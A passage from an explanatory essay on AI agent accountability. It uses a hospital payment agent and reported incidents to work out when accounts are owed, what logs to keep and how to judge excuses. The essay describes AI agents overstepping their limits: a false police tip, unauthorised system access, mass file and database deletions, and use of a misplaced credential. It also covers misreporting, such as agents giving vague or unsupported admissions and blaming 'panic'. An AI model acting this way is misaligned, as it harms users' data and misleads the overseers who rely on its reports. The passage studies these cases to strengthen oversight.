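The hospital should combine the three designs. The agent gives the first statement, because it is quick and people will ask it anyway. The hospital treats this as a proxy's statement and checks it against the record. The statement becomes the hospital's account only when a named person or department adopts it and accepts the consequences. If the account includes a claim such as "the agent was responsible for acting on that date", it is incomplete until it also identifies who was responsible for the agent.

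The table divides the duty to answer on that basis. The vendor's row applies only if the record shows that the agent had adequate instructions but did not follow them.

| Party | What it answers for | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent, as a proxy | Nothing in its own right; it reports what it read and did | Its supervisor, and anyone reviewing the payment | Drafts the request to return the money, for a person to approve |
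| Supervising employee | The agent's instructions, and how carefully they reviewed its payments | Head of finance | Corrects the instructions; faces discipline if the review was careless |
| Team that runs the approval system | A status that could be three days out of date | Head of finance, and the approver whose withdrawal had no effect | Makes withdrawals take effect at once |
| Hospital management | The decision to let an agent pay invoices, and the choice of supervisor | The hospital's board and its external auditor | Recovers the payment or bears the loss; adds the check on large sums |
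| Vendor | An agent that did not follow adequate instructions | The hospital, under the contract; a court if they disagree | Repairs the product for all its customers; compensates the hospital |

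## Deciding when an account is owed, and keeping the record for it

A hospital's purchasing agent may pay several hundred invoices a month. If the hospital demanded an account of each, nobody would have time to read them, so it needs a rule for which payments require one. It also needs a record of every payment, because it cannot know beforehand which ones somebody will question.

### A missed promise, not a missed optimum

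Cranefield and Oren explain the threshold with a taxi ride. The driver estimates that the trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger cannot reasonably call the driver to account, even though 20 was possible. The driver has to meet the expectation the estimate created. Service contracts that set a minimum level of performance work the same way.

At 31 minutes the driver has missed the estimate, but asking for an account still takes time and effort. A passenger who has missed an expensive flight may get compensation by asking, while one with an hour to spare will probably let it go. An AI agent can write an account in seconds, so most of the time and effort goes into reading it. The hospital should therefore set its threshold for requiring an account by how much its staff can read carefully.

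A threshold can also be wrong. In a fictional earthquake that Cranefield and Oren describe, a supply robot meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, and the wounded get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot's rule allowed a request only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was only two hours old. Since the robot had followed its rule, the operator lowers the limit to one hour. The operator also postpones the drones' maintenance so they can map more often, and within days several drones stop working. The hospital, which had set no maximum age for an approval status, could overreact to one bad payment in a similar way.

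### When bad luck is an excuse

An agent can confirm that an approval is valid, make the payment, and learn a minute later that the approver has changed their mind. Nobody should have to answer for that as misconduct. But if the hospital accepted every claim of bad luck, anyone could avoid accountability by making one.

Cranefield and Oren point out that human institutions decide how much risk is acceptable and appeal to best practice. A city council might maintain its storm drains to handle a once-in-20-years storm but not a once-in-100-years storm. After the worse storm, the council has a better defence if other cities do the same. How to build this into software is still an open question. Software might represent best practice as a set of norms, or it might also need to include the evidence for them, and best practice changes over time.

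An accepted level of risk also gives the hospital something to count against. Suppose it tolerates one payment on an outdated approval in every 10,000, and then finds four among 5,000 payments. At the tolerated rate it would expect half a case. If the errors are independent, the probability of four or more is

$$1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}+\frac{0.5^3}{6}\right)\approx 0.0018$$

or less than one in 500. Bad luck might excuse any one of the four payments, but it is a poor explanation for all of them. The hospital can do this calculation only if it knows how many payments went right, so it cannot limit its records to the failures.

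Luck excuses little in the case of the 12,000-euro invoice, because the old status displayed its date.

### When the law demands an answer

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at when American society and law oblige someone to explain a decision. They found three conditions:

- Somebody acted on the decision, and it affected a person other than the decision-maker. An investor who loses their own savings owes nobody an explanation, but one who loses a client's money may owe the client one.
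- It would be useful to know about an error, usually because the injured person could then get compensation, or because future decisions would improve.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look unreliable, the outcome may make no sense, or the decision-maker may have had an incentive to benefit at other people's expense.

The paper discusses explanations, but a demand based on a suspected error is a demand for an account. The three conditions are matters of degree. Weaker evidence of error is enough if the injury is serious and can be put right, and a minor injury is enough if the suspicion is strong. The hospital's payment meets all three conditions, since it cost the hospital money, the hospital may be able to recover that money, and the approval for the payment was no longer valid.

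In most American discrimination cases, the person complaining must first produce some evidence of intentional bias. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a particular race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain. Operators of AI agents could adopt a similar rule for harms that are visible only as a pattern, such as the AI secretary's repeated refusals to one student.

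Doshi-Velez and colleagues also stress that explanations take time. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors generally do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable. A hospital could similarly review its agent's account of every large payment at first and only a sample later. When the agent moves to a new version of the model, the hospital should go back to reviewing every one, since the old version's good results may not carry over.

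In Europe, the main new duties come from the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets people significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system obtain an explanation from the organisation that used it (Article 86). The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them (Article 73).

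It is less clear whether anyone can rely on these duties yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

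The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, under which provisions without a date of their own have applied since 2 August 2026, so the duties in both articles are formally in force. But those duties concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed sections. A teacher in the EU who asked today for an explanation of an algorithm's rating might therefore have to wait until December 2027, although a court could read the dates differently.

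The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the duties that clearly did start in August 2026 concern transparency, such as informing users and marking AI-generated content. These duties may help people realise that they have something to ask about. Paying a hospital's suppliers is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so in the purchasing case the duty to answer comes from the hospital's own rules and contracts.

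### Speaking before anyone asks

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

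The police could not have asked for an account, because they did not know about the tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic had notified them. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, so the delay did little harm. If it had reached one, detectives might have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

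Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice the tip and the other nine to tell the police. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, as in Article 73, would have covered only those nine days. To notice sooner, somebody has to look for untoward acts, not just broken instructions. Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but not to send forms. An alarm that checked only for breaches of that list could easily have missed the tip. The police and the public expect people not to invent evidence in a murder case, and the model broke that expectation.

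An early account will often be incomplete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

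Waiting for the larger search would have kept the affected organisations uninformed for longer. It is better to disclose early, state what nobody has checked yet, and correct the account later. An early account can also omit details for good reasons. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that covers the false tip, Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and tells readers that it has done so.

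An agent or its operator should therefore give an account before anyone asks when the people affected are unlikely to find out themselves, or when waiting would make the harm harder to undo. Both conditions applied to the hospital's payment. The approver had no reason to check on a purchase they had just stopped, and money is usually easier to recover on the day of the payment than a month later. People who discover the act on their own will also wonder whether somebody hid it.

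The agent should report to its supervisor, who decides what to tell outsiders. An agent that contacts suppliers or the police on its own initiative could do more damage than the original mistake. Small departures can go into a weekly list, so that staff still read the urgent messages.

### Agreeing in advance who may ask

The hospital can settle some of this before the agent makes its first payment. In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which one party may ask another for an account under conditions they have both agreed to. The party giving the account must control the process in question and be aware of the situation it has to account for. In their design, an agent must accept these requirements when it joins an organisation.

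They illustrate the need for such channels with a cash machine run by two software agents. One deals with the customer, and the other converts what the customer types into a number. If a customer types "one hundred", the second agent can report only that it found a letter where it expected a digit, which is correct but not much use. The first agent, which received the text from the customer, can ask them to try again if the report reaches it. The purchasing case has the same structure. The approval system can show that the approver withdrew the approval, and the agent can report that it read "approved", but both facts are needed to explain the payment.

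In other work, which Cranefield and Oren summarise, Baldoni and colleagues specify what an "accountability agreement" contains: who gives the account, who may ask for it, under what condition, for which task, and on what template. For the hospital, one agreement could read:

> If a payment for a ward invoice goes out after the approver has refused or withdrawn approval, the approver may ask the purchasing agent for an account, which the agent gives through its supervisor. The template for the account includes the rule that applied, the approval as the agent read it and its date, the time of the withdrawal, and the time of the payment.

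Baldoni and colleagues also let an agent state which resources it needs before it accepts a goal. If it asks for too little, it is accountable for presenting an impossible goal as possible. A purchasing agent would make this mistake if it accepted the rule on second approvals without asking for up-to-date approvals. In practice, its supervisor should ask on its behalf, since the supervisor is the one who will have to answer.

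Cranefield and Oren consider the approach practical when a system's parts share a view of the task and a single list of events is enough of an account. It is less suitable for open settings, where people and agents with different knowledge and norms have to debate what happened. It also leaves out anyone who never signed an agreement, such as the Philadelphia police. The hospital therefore also needs a default rule, such as allowing anyone who can show that a payment harmed them to ask about it.

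### What the record contains

Cranefield and Oren call the record of a task its "trace". It covers the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered and chose, its justifications, and the results it observed. An AI agent's record should also include its instructions, its permissions and the model version, because any of these may change before somebody asks for an account. The table shows a completed record for the hospital's payment, with invented times.

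| Field | The purchasing case | Captured by |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | An invoice for 12,000 euros; a second approval marked as given, dated Monday | The software that passes data to the agent |
| What was true at that moment | The approver had withdrawn the approval on Wednesday | The approval system |
| Instructions in force | Pay approved invoices by their due date; above 10,000 euros, require a second approval; no maximum age for a status | The hospital's IT department, with a version number |
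| Permissions in force | The agent could submit payments of any size | The payment system |
| Model | The exact version that was running | The software that runs the agent |
| Options considered | Pay or hold; the text the agent generated before paying cites the approval and mentions neither its date nor the ward's stock | The same software, which copies the text word for word |
| Action | Paid the invoice in full | The payment system |
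| Observed result | The bank accepted the payment; a later check showed that the ward had two days of stock left | The payment and stock systems |
| Times | Thursday: read the status at 10:41, paid at 10:42, checked the stock at 10:47 | One clock that all the systems share |

The first two rows have to be separate because the agent's excuse depends on the difference between them. If the hospital stored only the true state of the approval, it could not tell whether the agent had known about the withdrawal. The row on options is the weakest, because the text a model generates before it acts may not reflect what produced the act. The row is still worth keeping, since the agent generated that text before anyone questioned the payment.

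### Who may write it

The purchasing agent is not in the last column because people will use the record to check the agent's account, and an agent that could write or edit the record could make the two agree. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, requires that records describe what the system actually did, that they stay intact until someone reviews them, and that both facts be evident to the reviewer and to everyone who relies on the reviewer. Kroll adds that oversight is worthless if the party under review can fake compliance. The agent's supervisor and vendor may also have to answer for the payment, so they should not be able to edit the record either.

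Engineers can make later changes visible by chaining the entries. For each entry *e*ᵢ the system computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ∥ means that the system joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Somebody with full control of the system could recompute the whole chain, so the hospital should send the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every day.

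The chain cannot show that an entry was true or complete when the system wrote it. Kroll discusses a computerised lottery whose operator could run a correct program millions of times and choose the winner they preferred. Likewise, an agent could query an approval system repeatedly and use the one answer that allowed the payment. The record therefore has to contain every answer the agent received, including those it did not act on.

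### What to leave out, and how long to keep the rest

Cranefield and Oren doubt that any choice of what to record can be proved correct. The two sides may disagree about what is relevant, and events outside the agent's control can change what matters. A record limited to what the agent used when it paid the invoice would have left out the later stock check, which the hospital needs to rule out low supplies as the reason. Recording should therefore continue for a while after the act.

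Storing everything is a poor choice because an agent may be working for several parties at once, and an invoice for a made-to-measure implant may name a patient. The record can refer to such a document and leave the document in a system with stricter access. Kroll advises deciding first what oversight is necessary and then which records would support it. The hospital would therefore start from the accountability agreements. If a template requires the time of a withdrawal, the record has to contain it.

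The hospital also has to decide when to delete records. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, though that duty has been postponed. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a log kept for only six months might already have been deleted. If the hospital's auditors visit once a year, it should keep its payment records for longer than a year.

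## Choosing between an excuse, a justification and an admission

Once the hospital has a record of its 12,000-euro payment, it is better to settle the facts before drafting the account. A drafter who starts with the wording will probably choose the most sympathetic version and then look for facts to support it. The drafter first needs to know whether the payment was wrong in the circumstances and whether anything reduces the responsibility of the agent and the people behind it. If the payment was wrong and nothing reduces their responsibility, the only honest account is an admission.

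Scott and Lyman described only excuses and justifications. The social psychologist Peter Schönbach later added concessions and refusals. A concession is an admission, sometimes with an apology or an offer to make amends. In a refusal, the speaker denies the act or disputes the other person's right to ask about it.

Denials and unexplained admissions are both common in practice. In *An Attributional Approach to Accounts and Sanctions for Criminal Violence*, Felson and Ribner studied the statements of 226 men imprisoned in New York State for felonious assault, manslaughter or murder. About half of the men gave a justification, usually self-defence or a quarrel with the victim, and 19 per cent gave an excuse. Another 17 per cent denied their guilt and 14 per cent admitted it without any explanation, so almost a third of the statements fit neither of Scott and Lyman's two categories.

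### Excuses an agent could give

Scott and Lyman list four kinds of excuse as examples, not as a complete set: accident, lack of knowledge or free will, biological drives, and scapegoating.

People accept accidents as excuses because each person rarely has them. Somebody who keeps having the same accident gets a reputation for clumsiness, and people stop believing somebody who keeps blaming the traffic, which they cannot check. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a tool failure, in which the agent sends a correct command and other software mishandles it. In a borderline case from August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes this to a "variable collision", meaning that two parts of a program used the same name for different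 things. Anyone with the program can check for such a fault. But if the agent wrote the faulty lines, the collision is its own mistake and not a tool failure.

Scott and Lyman use the legal term "defeasibility" for excuses about knowledge and will. A person may plead that they lacked information, that somebody misled or forced them, or that drink or illness impaired them. An AI usually lacks information because its data is stale, but there are other causes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes a developer who told a Claude agent to change only a test copy of some files. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the real ones in 103 seconds. The cause seems to have been a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. Nobody has independently verified this story, but the folder listing that the agent read would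 test the excuse. If it showed an ordinary folder, the agent had little reason to suspect a link, but if it marked the folder as a junction, the excuse fails.

People also plead that they knew harm was possible but not how likely or serious it was. Scott and Lyman note that listeners often reject claims that someone didn't know the consequences, because they expect people to foresee the ordinary results of their actions. An agent that runs a deletion command can hardly claim that it didn't expect a deletion, though it may not have known how much the command would delete.

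"I was told to" is an excuse about will. According to Scott and Lyman, it sounds reasonable because everybody knows that people in organisations follow rules, but a grave enough act can discredit it, as the Nazi war crimes trials showed. With AI agents, the more common problem is that the instruction does not cover the act. The investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. *AI apologizes for deleting family photos* reports that the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and then deleted family photos. A yes to that request would have covered only the temporary files.

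Conflicting instructions are a better excuse if the agent could not ask which one to follow. The purchasing agent cannot use this excuse. Its due dates applied only to approved invoices, so it could have held this one without breaking either instruction.

A person who scapegoats claims that their conduct was a response to what somebody else did. The purchasing agent could truthfully write that the approval system showed an old status, and the hospital needs to know this. The explanation becomes scapegoating if the agent does not mention the date on the screen.

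### "My training made me do it"

Scott and Lyman's appeal to biological drives, mostly sexual ones, belongs to a wider group of excuses that appeal to fate. They suggest that people can blame the body for conduct they would rather not take responsibility for because it is always present but mysterious. An AI model's training seems well suited to the same use, since it affects everything the model does and not even the developers fully understand how.

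Training is a weak excuse because it also produced the payments that the purchasing agent made correctly, so it cannot by itself explain why this one went wrong. People who blame a drive also contrast it with a will that tried to resist it, but nobody has identified an untrained part of the agent that favored checking the date but was overridden. The agent's statements about its training are also closer to hearsay than testimony, because it has no special access to how its developers trained it.

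The claim can still be true, and the hospital can test it. It could present the same invoice with the same three-day-old status to the current model and the previous one, a hundred times each. If the current model paid 60 times and the previous one 5 times, the change of model would be a cause. But people trained and chose that model, so what sounds like an excuse from the agent would lead the hospital to seek an admission from the vendor and from whoever approved the upgrade.

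Citing a change of model during a task is closer to pleading impairment. In the home directory case, Anthropic's safety software had automatically switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed to it. An agent could fairly mention such a switch if it appears in the log. Again, the people who designed the switch would have to answer for it.

### Justifications, honest and otherwise

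Scott and Lyman took four of their justifications from Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 described the "techniques of neutralization" by which young offenders set aside rules they otherwise accept. In denial of injury, the offender claims that the act did little or no harm. In denial of the victim, the offender claims that the victim deserved it. Offenders who condemn the condemners point to others who did the same or worse and escaped punishment, and those who appeal to loyalties claim to have acted for people they owed something to. Scott and Lyman placed the fifth technique, denial of responsibility, among their excuses about knowledge and will.

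Sykes and Matza thought that offenders used these techniques before the act, to silence their own objections. Critics have asked whether offenders think of them only afterwards. This is hard to find out with people, but with an agent, investigators can check whether the reason appears in the text it generated before acting. A reason that appears only after somebody complains deserves much more suspicion than one that appears before the act.

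"No harm was done" is the AI form of denial of injury, and it often depends on somebody else's precautions. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that, after other recovery methods had failed, Davidov got the photos back because Apple keeps files deleted from iCloud for 30 days. An agent that claimed "no harm was done" would take credit for Apple's backup and ignore both Davidov's fright and the time it took to recover tens of thousands of files. The account should include the recovery as a fact about the remedy, but the recovery doesn't justify the deletion.

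"The user's interest required it" is an appeal to loyalties, the justification an agent is most likely to be able to use honestly. Suppose a ward would run out of a drug within the hour and nobody answered the agent's calls. Many hospitals would want the agent to order the drug and report the breach. Scott and Lyman note in a footnote that an appeal to loyalties becomes an excuse if the speaker grants that the act was wrong and blames the other person's hold over them. So "the ward needed it" is a justification and "the ward manager insisted" is an excuse, and they require different evidence.

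Several of the other types have no honest AI form:

- An agent should never argue that a victim deserved it. If the hospital authorises an agent to block a fraudulent supplier, the authorisation justifies the block, and the agent has no grievance of its own to add.
- Self-fulfilment was the justification Scott and Lyman heard from LSD users in San Francisco, who mostly saw nothing wrong in what they were doing. An agent might write that it was trying out a better method. If the hospital had allowed experiments, the permission would be the justification; if not, the agent's development is no reason to risk the hospital's money.
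- A sad tale is a selection of facts, often distorted, about a dismal past. "I had already processed 400 invoices in this session" would be one. It becomes a usable excuse only if the record shows a mechanism, for instance that the software had dropped the approval rule from the text the model was working from. By then it is a tool failure.

Felson and Ribner would take the sad tale off this list. They define an excuse as denying that one caused or intended the act, and a justification as giving reasons for an intended act. By that definition, "I had an unhappy childhood" is an excuse, because it cites outside forces and doesn't claim that the act was right. This seems correct, and it matters for a designer because a hospital that accepted a sad tale as a justification would be agreeing that the payment was proper.

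They also reclassify condemning the condemners, which they equate with "everyone does it". If everyone does it, the act reveals little about the particular person, so the claim reduces personal causation. This reclassification is less convincing, because the phrase has at least two other uses. "You do it too" often attacks the questioner's standing, which makes it one of Schönbach's refusals. And if staff at the hospital regularly pay on old approvals, that is evidence of what the hospital expects, much as other cities' storm drains are evidence of what a council should have built. The agent's supervisor may want to raise the point when the hospital reviews its rule, but it would not make this payment valid.

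The table covers the types that remain. The facts in the third column all have to hold.

| What an agent might claim | Type | Facts that must hold | Record entry that proves or defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool failed | Accident | The agent's command was correct, the tool mishandled it, and such failures are rare | The exact command, the tool's response, and a count of similar failures |
| The data was out of date | Lack of knowledge | The agent had not seen newer data and had no reason to doubt what it saw | Everything the agent read, including dates and warnings |
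| My instructions conflicted | Lack of free will | No available action satisfied both instructions, and the agent could not ask | Both instructions, and the actions and contacts available |
| I was told to | Lack of free will | Someone with authority gave an instruction that covered this act | The instruction word for word, its author, and any rule that overrode it |
| Another system misled me | Scapegoating, unless the agent also states its own part | The other system supplied false information, and the agent relied on it | The other system's output, and its true state at that time |
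| No harm was done | Denial of injury | Nobody lost anything, and the rule serves no purpose beyond preventing that loss | Losses, recovery work, and the stated purpose of the rule |
| The user's interest required it | Appeal to loyalties | The agent knew of the need before acting, and no permitted action would have met it | The time at which the agent learned of the need, and its attempts to ask |

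### The agent that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's statement with a long complaint. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud company Railway, but the volume held the live data.

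When Crane asked the agent why, it began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing and admitting that it had guessed. The rest of the reply had the following parts.

| What the agent wrote | What this establishes | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | A possible excuse: it did not know how far the deletion would reach | The text it generated before the deletion |
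| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | A specific missing check | The log of its requests to Railway |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | Another specific missing check | The log of pages it opened |
| Its rules forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them | That it could quote a rule, but not that the rule covered this act | The rules in force that day |
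| "you never asked me to delete anything" | That it cannot plead "I was told to" | The conversation up to the deletion |
| It acted alone to "fix" the mismatch and should have asked first | A motive, and an admission | The text before the deletion, for the motive |
| "I violated every principle I was given" | Very little, since the four failings it then lists mostly repeat earlier lines | The full set of rules, compared with the log |

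The line about git is odd because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, without using git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent argued that deleting a database is far worse than the commands the rule names. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the rule did not cover the case. By calling this a plain violation, the agent took the blame for a failing that was partly the fault of the people who wrote its rules.

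The agent's statement, as Crane quotes it, also doesn't mention the access token the agent needed to delete the volume. An access token works like a password for software. Crane writes that the agent went looking for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains, and taking a credential meant for another purpose is arguably worse than guessing about a volume. Felson and Ribner noticed something similar in their prison data, where an offender can pick one part of an event to account for, such as the victim's death, and leave the rest unexplained.

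The agent also did not mention the conditions that made the loss so large. Crane lists several: Railway's tokens were not limited to particular operations, its interface deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, and it stored backups in the same volume as the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* also treats the loss of the backups as Railway's contribution to the damage. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which concedes a failing without identifying it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

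PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it had kept the token where the agent could find it and its latest recoverable backup elsewhere was three months old. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, puts more weight on PocketOS letting the agent work with access to the live system. Crane's defence is that nobody at PocketOS knew how much the token allowed and that Railway gave no warning when they created it, which is an excuse in Scott and Lyman's sense. Railway could confirm or refute the claim about the warning by producing the screen that PocketOS saw. Not knowing how much the token allowed doesn't explain why PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

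Crane treats the agent's statement as a confession and as proof that the safeguards failed. The deletion itself is good evidence that they failed, but the statement adds less because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry customer. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution for this reason and notes that the data was eventually recovered.

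### The apology to a law professor

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He posted on 5 November that Claude had, the day before, deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. Sigmalive's *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026) reproduces the post.

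Claude had reported the deletion before Baude noticed it. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), its first message did the following:

- It named the files: the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and the class notes from 2023 in the top-level folder. Baude could check this against his folders.
- It called the deletion accidental. This is an excuse without a mechanism, since Claude did not identify a command or a fault.
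- It stated that the files had not yet been restored. Baude needed to know this most urgently. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) translates the line as saying that they could not be restored, but Sina's version fits better with what Claude proposed next.
- It reported the state of the original task. It had found one wrong page reference, which Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) places at pages 484 and 485, and had not edited the notes.
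- It asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the statement that made the headlines: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". In the first sentence, Claude accepts Baude's anger but gives no information about the deletion. In the second, it confirms that it deleted the files, which Baude already knew, and adds a cause that he could not check.

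The earlier message is less moving and a much better account. Baude could act on nearly every line of it.

Neither message, as reported, addresses why Claude could delete the current syllabus when its task concerned old notes. Cross writes that the model, interface and permissions are undisclosed, and that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or permissions broader than anybody intended. A bug would be Anthropic's failing or another developer's. Broad permissions might be Baude's failing, or the result of a default setting he never saw. Claude ruled out these possibilities by blaming its own carelessness, but gave no evidence against them, so its admission may be false.

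### Whether "carelessness" or "panic" is a cause

When we call a person careless, we mean that they could have taken some precaution and did not. An account that calls an agent careless should therefore identify the missing precaution, such as listing the files before deleting them or using a pattern that matched only the files it needed. The log can show whether the agent took these precautions, but somebody has to decide which precautions the agent should have taken before we can judge whether it was careless.

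"Panic" is worse, because it refers to a state of mind that nobody can check. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a change freeze and apologised for a "catastrophic failure". The agent reportedly wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. An engineer could recreate the empty queries and see whether the agent deletes the data again. If it does, the engineer has found a trigger, and calling it panic adds only a comparison with a frightened person, which makes the failure sound more forgivable.

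Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. His reply was more useful than the agent's because he identified a condition people could change.

Agents can do better than "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", which gives no checkable cause for the deletion. Futurism describes a Google coding agent that wiped a user's D: drive. The agent wrote that it was "horrified" and "deeply, deeply sorry", but it also cited its logs and reported that a command meant to clear a project's cache appeared to have targeted the root of the drive, the top level that contains everything else. Without the emotional language, its account would still include a cause that could be checked.

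### The hospital's payment, written three ways

Here is the payment as an excuse:

> The agent paid the invoice because the status it read showed a second approval. The approver had withdrawn that approval, but the agent did not know this and had no way of telling that the status was out of date.

Everything is true except the final clause, which the date on the status contradicts. Without that clause, the excuse covers only the agent's ignorance of the withdrawal.

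As a justification:

> The agent paid without a valid second approval because the ward was two days from running out of supplies. Keeping patients supplied mattered more than waiting for an approver.

This account fails because the record shows that the agent checked the stock only after paying. It would be weak even if the agent had checked first, because two days is long enough to phone an approver.

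As an admission:

> The agent paid 12,000 euros without the valid second approval that the hospital requires above 10,000 euros. The status it relied on was three days old and displayed its date, and the agent did not check for a newer one. The payment was wrong. The hospital's management, which deployed the agent, accepts responsibility for it.

The facts support this version best, but it omits whether the agent had seen the withdrawal. The approver would want to know this, because an agent that pays after seeing a refusal poses a different danger from one that overlooks a date. The hospital should therefore add that the agent had not seen the withdrawal. This technically makes the statement a partial excuse again, and the approver can decide how much weight to give that fact.

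An admission can also go too far. "I ignored the approval rule through my own carelessness" would sound more contrite but be less accurate. According to the record, the agent cited the second approval before paying, so it seems to have applied the rule badly rather than ignored it. An agent that ignores rules needs a different repair from one that trusts old data. Account-givers can have a motive to admit too much, since Felson and Ribner found the lightest sentences among offenders who admitted guilt without explanation. A drafter should therefore require a record entry for each admission, just as for each excuse.

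### A template

The drafter fills in the words in italics and deletes whichever half of the fourth line the record does not support.

1. At *time*, *the agent and its version* did *the act*, which affected *people or property*.
2. The rule was *the exact wording*. The act *broke it, or fell under a stated exception*.
3. Before acting, the agent had read *information, with dates*. It had not checked *what it should have checked*.
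4. *A named person or organisation* accepts responsibility for *this part*. Responsibility for *that part* is reduced, or the act was right, because of *a fact*, as *a record entry* shows.
5. *Permissions, backups or design choices* also contributed. *Named parties* answer for those.
6. The present state is *what is lost, what is recoverable, and by when*.
7. Nobody has yet established *whatever remains unknown*.
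8. *A named person* stands by this statement. Anyone affected can inspect *these entries* and dispute it with *this contact*.

The fourth line cannot include "carelessness" or "panic", because neither is a fact with a record entry. The seventh lets the drafter say that the cause is unknown, which should make it less tempting to invent one. An apology can go before or after these lines but cannot replace any of them.

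PocketOS could have used the template to write to the rental companies, whose customers were arriving on a Saturday morning to collect cars that the companies had no record of. Using only what Crane reported at the time, it might have read:

> On Friday an AI coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held your bookings and their backups. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token that we had created to manage web domains and left in an unrelated file. We did not know that the token allowed deletions, but we are responsible for where we kept it and for having no recent backup anywhere else. Railway, our hosting company, allows such deletions without confirmation and is responsible for that. We have restored a copy from three months ago and are rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has not yet told us whether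 it can recover the rest. We do not know why the agent deleted the volume when it could have reported the problem. You can dispute any of this with Jer Crane, who stands by this statement.

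## Fitting the account to its audience and answering questions

Different people could reasonably ask PocketOS what had happened, but they would have needed different answers. A letter that satisfied the car rental companies would have been little use to an engineer at Railway, who needed the exact command and the token used to run it. A customer waiting at the counter on Saturday morning would have wanted to know only whether there was a car.

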